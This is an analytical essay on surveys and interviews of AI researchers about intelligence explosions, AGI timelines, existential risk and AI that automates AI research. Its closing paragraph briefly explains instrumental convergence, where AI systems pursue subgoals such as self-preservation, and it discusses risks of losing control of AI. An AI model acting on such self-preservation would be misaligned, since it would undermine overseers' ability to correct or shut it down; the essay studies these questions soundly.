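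The three questions have different starting points. The argument question assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research and development, in every field. The other two count from when HLMI exists, and HLMI only has to be feasible, so a laboratory could have it while people still did most of the world's research. If companies, universities and regulators took three years to hand that work over to AI, the two-year period would end before the argument's condition was met.

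The time allowed also differs. Suppose a respondent thinks the argument is 50% likely to be correct and that, if it is, the tenfold speed-up is equally likely to come in any of the first five years after AI takes over research. If AI takes over as soon as HLMI exists, the chance of a speed-up within two years of HLMI is 50% × 2/5, or 20%, which happens to be the survey's median. If the handover takes a year, only one of the five years falls within those two years, and the chance drops to 10%.

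Respondents also judged whether the argument was correct, and the argument was only that the loop "could" have this effect, whereas the speed-up and superintelligence questions were about what will happen. Someone who found the reasoning sound but expected governments to restrict the machines, or electricity to run short, could rate the argument highly and still give either outcome a low probability. Chalmers called such obstacles defeaters and kept them out of his premises for the same reason.

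Respondents could give high figures for thirty years without believing in an explosion. A rate of progress that rises gradually, by 8% a year, is ten times higher after thirty years. To become ten times higher in two years, it would have to more than triple each year. A respondent who gave the argument a 50% chance of being right could reach the median of 80% by thinking that a slower rise to the same level is 60% likely if the argument is wrong.

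### Machines that are only cheaper

The words "or vastly cheaper" make the superintelligence question a poor measure of belief in superintelligence. HLMI by definition does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If engineers then cut its running costs enormously without improving its abilities, the result would meet the question's condition.

Falling hardware prices alone might be enough for a "yes". Elsewhere in the 2016 survey, AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years. At that pace it would fall by a factor of 8,000 in thirty years, so anyone who expected the trend to continue should have been almost certain of a "yes" within thirty years. The median answer that year was 50%. Respondents may have expected the trend to slow greatly, but it seems more likely that many of them overlooked the remark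 about cost and answered about ability alone. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

The problem is smaller for the two-year period, because hardware costs falling at the same pace would not halve in that time. The 10% median is therefore the more informative of the two results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the question as being about AI that performs "vastly better than humans in all tasks" and does not mention cost, so its readers would not know about the problem.

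AI Impacts tested its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each one meant. That should have caught the worst misunderstandings, but testers may not notice that they have skipped a phrase.

### Do half of researchers believe in an intelligence explosion?

Press accounts sometimes report that about half of AI researchers believe in an intelligence explosion. That number can be found in the table, where 53% of respondents in 2023 chose "about even chance" or one of the two higher bands for the argument question. AI Impacts summarised its 2022 results in the same way, reporting that 54% gave the argument a probability above 40%.

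That describes the answers accurately, but it doesn't show that half of researchers believe the argument. A person who thinks a claim is 45% likely to be true doesn't believe it. One could equally report that 71% of the 2023 respondents thought the argument had an even chance at best, which would make the field sound sceptical. Only 29% gave it more than 60%, and the middle band runs from 41% to 60%, so the share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong could be anything from 29% to 53%. With 299 answers, sampling error could also move the 53% by nearly six points in either direction.

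Even the 29% agreed only to a conditional claim. A researcher who was sure that AI would never do most research could still choose "quite likely", because the answer concerns only what would happen if it did.

The argument is also narrower than what many readers will understand by "intelligence explosion". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in the Future of Life Institute article *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, describes it as machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence and producing "systems beyond human comprehension". Respondents to the argument question judged only a claim about the speed of technological progress, and AI Impacts did not say how to measure that speed.

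The share of respondents who thought an explosion at least as likely as not, given HLMI, measures belief more fairly. In 2016, at least a quarter of respondents gave a 50% chance or more to a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within two years of HLMI. No more than a quarter gave a chance above 25% to machines becoming vastly better than humans in that time. Believers were therefore a substantial minority if an explosion means faster technology, and a smaller one if it means superintelligence.

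Grace and colleagues are more careful in their text than some of their readers have been. They conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave the possibility "substantial credence", which fits the answers well. The caption to their chart of the argument question is less accurate. According to the caption, most respondents gave at least about an even chance to progress becoming ten times faster within five years of HLMI, but the question doesn't mention HLMI. In 2016, though, the definition of HLMI headed the group of questions that included this one, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues also printed the chart's percentages in reverse, with "quite likely" beside 0–20%, so anyone who relied on the numbers would read the result backwards.

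### Which parts of Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments the answers bear on

None of the three questions tests Chalmers's equivalence premise, that people will build human-level AI before long, because respondents had to assume that advanced machines would exist. The superintelligence question mostly concerns his amplification premise, the step from "AI+" to something far beyond it, since a machine that does every task better than human workers has already reached or nearly reached AI+. Chalmers allowed decades for that step, so the thirty-year answer is the relevant one. The median of 60% supports him mildly, and the wording about cost weakens that support further.

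The argument question comes closest to the proportionality thesis, since both involve better AI producing further improvements in AI. But the argument's conclusion is about technology as a whole, whereas the thesis is about each AI generation's ability to design the next. Technology as a whole could be harder to speed up, because new drugs need trials and new factories take time to build. The speed-up question is also about technology as a whole, which connects it to Chalmers's worry that an explosion might be confined to abilities of no wider interest. A respondent who expected AI to improve explosively while the rest of technology lagged behind should have given low answers to both questions.

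Answers to another set of survey questions suggest why many respondents might have doubted the loop. AI Impacts asked people to imagine that only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade. The median respondent in 2022 thought there would have been 25% less progress. If each halving of effort cuts progress by a quarter, each doubling raises it by a third, and a tenfold speed-up takes eight doublings, or 256 times the effort. Machines that can be copied might supply that much labour. But respondents thought cheaper hardware had mattered more, and adding researchers does not add hardware. Their median estimate was that 60% of the progress would have been lost if computing costs had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty. The calculation about effort extrapolates far from a rough estimate. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood these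 questions, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100% in 2023.

Bostrom's three takeoff speeds match the survey's periods only loosely. A jump within two years would include all of his fast takeoffs, which last days at most, and the quicker moderate ones. The thirty-year period also includes some slow takeoffs, and the argument question's five-year limit covers fast and moderate ones together. So the surveys can't show how many researchers expect a takeoff in days, but they do set a rough upper limit, since a typical respondent who gave 10% to a jump within two years cannot have given more to one within a week.

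The ceiling is more informative than it looks, because the survey's jump is shorter than Bostrom's. His takeoff starts below HLMI and ends well above machines that outperform people at every profession. Respondents thought even the shorter jump was unlikely within two years. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a similar event a 5% chance. These surveys suggest that mainstream researchers up to 2023 considered a fast takeoff improbable but not absurd, and were divided about anything slower.

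None of the three questions isolates the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates only AI research and speeds up only AI progress. That requires much less than HLMI or the automation of nearly all research and development. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about this narrower possibility in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

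## The AAAI and UCL surveys of attitudes to AGI

AI Impacts asked researchers for dates and probabilities, but two surveys first published in March 2025 mostly asked for opinions. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the University College London (UCL) survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. These results are compatible, because someone who doubts that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI can still believe that other methods will.

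### Who answered the AAAI survey

AAAI's 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely. For a new study of the field, the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, chose 24 experienced researchers, including Stuart Russell, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, including AGI.

*2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) describes a survey meant to add the opinion of "the entire AAAI community". The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate the response rate from it.

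Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% chose public perceptions of AI. If the share for AGI was in the same range, only about 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions, though press reports usually apply the results to all 475. Even 150 answers would be enough to show that most participants held a particular view, but not that the participants were typical of the field. The chapter on embodied AI warns about this self-selection.

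### The 76% and the other answers about AGI

76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. The think tank Brookings quotes this as the main result.

A respondent who expected AGI by 2035 from some new combination of techniques should have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible, so the result can't show how many researchers doubt that AGI is possible or when they expect it. It also doesn't contradict the AI Impacts forecasts, since people who gave a date for high-level machine intelligence did not have to say what method would produce it.

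Some news coverage blurred the difference between whether scaling will produce AGI and when AGI will arrive. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the forecasts of company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". His forecast was about timing, and it could have been right if Anthropic found something better than scaling.

Respondents were sceptical about neural networks more generally. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought neural networks alone are not enough for AGI. In the questions on reasoning, AAAI asked what minimum share of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and logical statements. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least half and the other 38.2% said a quarter or less. Among those who chose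 this topic, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so some may have been judging the importance of their own speciality. But only 23.7% thought a process needs a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so most were not logicians defending formal methods.

AAAI also asked respondents to choose between priorities, and 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. Few people would openly prefer an unacceptable balance, so 23% is perhaps surprisingly high. RTInsights adds that a minority wanted to halt AGI research until people know how to control such systems fully, while most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. At least that minority probably took the prospect of AGI seriously, since people who thought it impossible would have little reason to want a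 halt.

### What counts as a current approach

The 76% made a forecast that can be checked only if we know what "current AI approaches" covers. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced the phrase with the narrower "large language models". Commenting on the report, Russell was more specific about scaling. He told *New Scientist* that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued" about a year earlier, a remark repeated in TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough*.

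Developers have since relied heavily on reasoning models and agents in addition to conventional scaling. Reasoning models learn, largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to work through many steps before they reply. Agents use tools such as web browsers and programming environments to carry out long tasks. The successes of both fit the majority's view that more scaling would not be enough if they are considered new methods, but count against it if they are considered the current approach with more computing power applied in new places. AAAI's chapter on reasoning treats reasoning models as a separate line of research, which favours considering them new, but respondents could interpret the question as they liked.

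Agents also make the 84% figure hard to interpret. A language model that calls a calculator or a logical solver is no longer a neural network alone, and AAAI's chapter on factuality already described such tools in early 2025. If AGI arrives in this form, the 84% could say they were right, though many of them probably expected a deeper change in how the models themselves work.

On the broad reading, confident pessimism is now harder to justify. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected to take decades, using methods developed directly from those of 2024. This doesn't prove the 76% wrong, because machines still can't match people at everything, but it suggests that anyone who based their answer on AI's weak mathematical reasoning should now be less sure of it.

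Whether AGI has arrived depends partly on the definition. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a *Nature* piece in which four scholars at its San Diego campus argue that language models are already AGI by reasonable standards, since people can be generally intelligent without being perfect or mastering every task. They propose three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. The mathematical results of 2026 are arguably evidence at the third level, in one field. Anyone who accepts this definition has to conclude either that the 76% were wrong or that they were right only because the methods changed before AGI arrived. Under AI Impacts' stricter definition, the question is still open. Rossi said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that different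 people mean different things by AGI.

### The UCL survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL survey. The team wanted to know whether AI researchers share the views of company leaders and prominent scientists, and how far they differ from the public. They collected 43,325 articles from January 2020 to February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, in the subject areas of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. They emailed 99,516 of the articles' 165,226 authors, picked at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

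The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, of whom 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited, and believes this is the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

The survey covers a broader population than AI Impacts does. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involves AI. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of respondents. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States and only 8% in China, perhaps partly because the survey was in English.

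Respondents rated how much they agreed with the statement that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, and 25% chose neither. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported the statement as a claim that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and explained AGI as a system at least as good as people at most tasks, but the survey team had deliberately given respondents no definition. The team also didn't ask for a date, so someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree.

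A researcher who thought AGI 80% likely, or who thought that governments could still choose to prevent it, had good reason to disagree that it was inevitable. Anyone who thought AGI impossible should also have disagreed, so at most roughly 24% of respondents rejected AGI in principle, unless some of those people chose the neutral answer because they found the term meaningless. At least 51% thought AGI possible. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings, but that describes only about half of the respondents.

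If the AAAI and UCL percentages applied to the same group of people, at least 27% of the group (51 + 76 − 100) would think both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce it. The surveys had different samples, but the two beliefs are consistent, and Yann LeCun and François Chollet hold views close to this combination.

Tech Brew points out that researchers answered the UCL survey before reasoning models came out. Their forecasts had already shifted sharply around the release of ChatGPT, so the UCL figures may not describe what the same people think now. AI Impacts has now published its own 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

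### What worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers in people's own words. The team tried sorting them with software, found the results unhelpful, and read them instead. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer.

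No single worry dominated the responses. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) cited existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence.

The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to the 3% gives about 12%, more than any single category. This is an upper limit, since one answer could fall into several categories and some of those worries concern present-day systems. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn’t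 tell the full story" for this reason. Still, nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse, so existential risk remains well behind when related categories are merged for both.

The "normal technology" conclusion goes further than the answers support. Half of the same respondents said that AGI is inevitable, which does not obviously fit the view that AI is a normal technology. Most researchers who expect AGI evidently do not fear it above everything else, and someone can expect it but worry more about fraud. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

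### The dispute over asking for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They argue that doing so treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They also argue that asking for this probability decides in advance which risk matters and leaves no room for people who think about harm in other ways. They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They would rather ask scientists to reflect on their own field. They cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

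O'Donovan and colleagues are right that expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it, and AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough. Their claim about uncertainty is weaker. A single median does hide disagreement, but the full set of answers shows it, and answering "40%" expresses more uncertainty than "agree" or "disagree" allows. They also praise the AAAI survey as an example of the reflective approach, although its best-known result is a prediction about scaling. The statement in their own survey that AGI is inevitable is also a prediction, but it gives no date or probability.

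The survey also doesn't properly test their conclusion that "distance lends enchantment". They compared researchers with the British public, who were much less optimistic about AI. Among the public, 36% saw no way for AI to have a positive effect on people's lives, against less than 1% of researchers. The theory concerns people one step away from the work, presumably including investors and officials, whom the team did not survey.

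AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even unreliable guesses can show that this is false. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, so it is better to hear well-informed people's guesses than to rely on unstated ones.

AI Impacts in turn criticises the UCL survey's method. It compares the 4% response rate with its own 15%, says the UCL team reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, calls the choice of population opaque, and notes that the team left out 20% of completed surveys. Some of this is no longer fair, because the 2026 paper explains how the team built its list and says it kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which presumably accounts for the exclusions. The response rates also aren't directly comparable,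 since the 4% counts only the responses the team analysed, while the 15% counts everyone who answered anything. Counting everyone who reached the end of each survey gives response rates of about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts.

That is still a large difference, and the objection about non-response bias remains. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, but unlike AI Impacts, they did not compare respondents with non-respondents. A similar survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues had a response rate only slightly higher, at 8%, but the UCL survey's low rate means that small differences in its results deserve little weight.

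### Open questions and prompted probabilities

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. Taken separately, these figures would suggest that researchers were alarmed and UCL's 3.4% that they were barely concerned.

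The same people could give both impressions. Suppose everyone in a group thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation. If they all name misinformation as their greatest worry, their answers to an open question won't mention extinction, because it records only what they rank first, but their median answer to a probability question will be 5%. Whether people rank extinction first depends on whether they weigh a harm by its size as well as its likelihood, and the UCL respondents had no instructions on how to do that.

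The UCL survey shows how large this effect can be. When respondents could tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew, but only 8.8% named it as their greatest worry in the open question. A low share in the open question doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about a risk, so the 3.4% figure for existential risk doesn't show that they dismiss it.

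Answers to an open-ended question also depend on what comes to mind. According to AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several periods of over-promising. Researchers with that habit might not mention extinction unprompted but still give it a substantial probability if asked about it.

Prompting can also distort answers in the other direction, because a question about extinction raises the idea with people who may never have considered it, and "5%" may just mean "small". AI Impacts replies that someone who really meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is a good answer to the claim that people merely rounded up, but the figures are still not firm, because they were inconsistent across the three versions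 of the question that AI Impacts put to different people. Two versions were narrower than the general one, with one limited to loss of control and the other to the next 100 years. One of these two had a median of 10%, while the general version had a median of 5%, even though it includes both narrower cases and so must be at least as likely as either.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts also says that, in her experience, researchers commonly express more concern about problems other than extinction, so the two teams agree on that point. Their results are consistent with many researchers considering a catastrophe possible but few thinking of it first. A survey could measure how many fit that description by putting both questions to the same people, with the open-ended one first so that the other could not influence the answers to it.

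## Interviews with researchers about AI that improves AI

Three interview studies have asked researchers about AI that automates only AI research, a case the AI Impacts questions left out. In the largest, by Field and colleagues, 16 of the 25 participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 held both views.

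### Two earlier studies

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how much of their work AI would take over within five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. All eight thought any speed-up would come mainly from automating engineering, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about when that would happen.

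Owen also showed the researchers sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a language model and testing the result. Six of the eight predicted that an AI able to do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial share of their work hours, and six doubted that AI would be able to do them soon. One thought such an AI would automate 60% of their time. If the other 40% took as long as before, that person's work would go at most 2.5 times as fast.

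Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked instead what would happen after full automation. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), they interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewees had to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had replaced every employee. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. These are their estimates of how long it would then take to make several years of normal progress:

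| Researcher | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years (1.5 times as fast) | 4–5 years (2–2.5 times) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | – | – | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) |
| 3 | – | – | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 0.3 years (10 times) | 3–4 years (2.5–3.3 times) | – |
| 5 | 1 year (3 times) | 1–2 years (5–10 times) | – |

Even the highest estimate is far below 900. Most of the five gave the same reason, that experiments take time to run and computing power is limited. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts and thought their sample leaned towards people who expect fast progress, which makes the agreement about a bottleneck more convincing.

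The estimates conflict on whether progress would keep accelerating. Researchers 1 and 5 gave larger average speed-ups for longer periods, as a feedback loop would produce. Researcher 4 gave a smaller average speed-up for a longer period, as would happen if the easy gains ran out.

### The 25 interviews of 2025

The 25 participants came from a literature search, workshops, referrals and personal contacts. Some of those contacts came from an AI alignment training programme that also funded the study. Seven participants worked at one of the five leading companies, and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five worked at other firms or nonprofits.

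Field and colleagues give two versions of the definition of an intelligence explosion that they used in the interviews. One ends in "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and the other in explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Exponential growth can be slow, so someone could reasonably expect the first without expecting the second.

Their definition of automated AI research was also broad, covering any system that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. The coding assistants of 2025 arguably did that already. They mentioned a stricter definition, which requires AI that could replace any remote researcher at a leading company, but did not use it.

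Severin Field, the first author, identified the themes in the transcripts alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have found the same ones. To sort participants into categories, such as how serious they thought the risk was, the team used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose researchers took part. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time and could mark a position as unclear. The team's published prompt also required supporting quotations, which make mistakes easier to catch. Two of the reported results seem inconsistent, as Field and colleagues write in one place that only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and in another that all but one acknowledged the possibility.

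The interviewer asked participants directly how worried they were about automated research compared with other AI risks. This is one reason the result of 20 out of 25 is so far from the UCL survey, where 3.4% named existential risk in answer to an open question. Someone could also share the participants' worries and still doubt an explosion. In 18 interviews the concern was that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 that institutions would not adapt in time. Even a moderate acceleration could have both effects.

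The 16 doubters were participants who expressed scepticism "at some point in their transcripts", according to Field (2026) in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. One doubtful remark therefore counted as much as outright rejection, so the number who thought an explosion unlikely could be well below 16.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and 20 of them ranked automated research among the worst risks. The share of all those invited who hold that view could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who declined an interview disagrees, to 97%, if they all agree. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which probably brought in a wider range of arguments but doesn't make the sample representative.

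### What could hold the process back

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence. AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects itself. Field reports that of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The interviewees were more optimistic about scaling than respondents to the AAAI survey, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But AI research is a narrower goal than general intelligence, and the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to the idea to begin with.

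Participants named computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews, more than any other. Some thought companies would solve the problem by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Some evidence now comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck were wrong, since extra AI labour had already produced a large speed-up, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. Researcher 1 in Davidson's earlier study had expected full automation to make the next three years of progress only 1.5 times as fast. That now looks low but is not clearly wrong, because METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D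 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Researchers discussed data in five interviews. Participant 3, a company researcher, thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". This constraint is weakest in programming, where a computer can check whether code works, so developers can produce training data easily. It is stronger in drug discovery, where confirming one result can take months or years of laboratory work.

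Participant 1, also at a company, said that a model must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before AI can improve itself. Until recently, models could not do this. Once they can, people no longer have to check every step, and human time stops limiting progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on the route to superintelligence, suggests that self-improvement might instead fizzle out because methods of feedback and evaluation cannot grow fast enough at the required quality.

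Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Participant 17, a PhD student, argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student also argued that models tend to learn what is typical. Two participants thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was discarding the bad ones.

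Better judgement about which ideas to test would also reduce the computing power that research needs. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If it has to test them all, it runs 100 experiments for every success. If it can first pick out nine tenths of the good ideas and reject nine tenths of the bad ones, it tests 9 good and 99 bad ideas, or 12 experiments per success. An AI that only wrote code faster would still need 100 experiments per success, and it would reach the computing bottleneck sooner.

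### Evidence that would change their minds

In 22 interviews, participants described milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. AI has since reached some of these milestones, mostly ones that involve doing well-defined work.

The most concrete was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Participant 1 assumed that it would keep doubling every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in the month the interviews began. Four doublings would bring that to about 36 hours, so the assumed trend would reach 40 hours around the end of 2026.

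AI reached that point roughly on time. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

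The exact figure is uncertain. METR's previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and for many of the longer tasks it has added, METR had to estimate how long people would take. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

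Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to be careful with the early part of the trend, but Participant 1's forecast began above two hours. A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in actual research.

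Some participants wanted a demonstration that AI could do research on its own. Participant 25, a nonprofit researcher, suggested an AI that trains a medium-sized language model with very little human help. Field describes a system that comes close to this, built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent changes the training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), it "remains unclear" whether such loops make research at the leading companies more efficient.

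Field also lists top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones passed since the interviews. But Participant 1 already cited those results in 2025, so they are not new evidence.

Participant 25 thought the most useful step would be to measure directly how much AI helps researchers at the leading companies, and named a tenfold gain as a milestone. METR's study of Anthropic is a measurement of this kind. It found a doubling in the pace of progress, which is different from a doubling in each researcher's productivity, but the result does not suggest that the tenfold milestone has been reached.

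AI has not yet met the milestones that depend on judgement. Participant 21, from a large technology company, would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas in fields they had not trained on. METR's November tests included similar tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

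Participant 17's milestone was an AI that proposes a new training method and shows that it works on a large model. Outsiders may not find out when this happens, because a company would have good reason to keep such a method secret. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and four expected a public release.

### Why company and university researchers disagree

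Company researchers were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automating AI research, but there were exceptions in both groups. Participant 13, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while Participant 6, who works at a company, expected gradual change. Former company researchers had mixed views. The groups had seven and nine people, so one person's answer changes a group's percentage by more than ten points. Nationality may also matter, since a professor in China reported that people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away.

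Participants offered several explanations for the divide, including that company researchers are closer to the systems. Participant 10, who had worked at a leading company, said that people there remember what models could do two years earlier and which objections turned out to be false. Company staff do see evidence that others don't. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain, so seeing it might not settle the disagreement. And the trend that Participant 1 extrapolated correctly was public, so academics could have made the same forecast.

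Another explanation is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. An earlier survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025), gives this some support. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.40, industry respondents 2.29 and safety researchers 3.57.

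Working in industry evidently did not make people more optimistic about current methods. However, the "industry" group had only 18 members and could include engineers at any company, so this doesn't rule out a difference at the leading companies. The safety researchers are more informative because most came from a fellowship in Cambridge, not from a leading company, and they still believed in current methods more than any other group. Apparently, a group can have this much confidence without special access to the systems, because its members chose their careers based on that belief or spend time among people who share it. Separating self-selection from the effect of closeness to the systems would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they joined a company.

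Field ran that survey mainly to explain disagreement about risk. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% knew at least fairly well what "instrumental convergence" meant, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried, so Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

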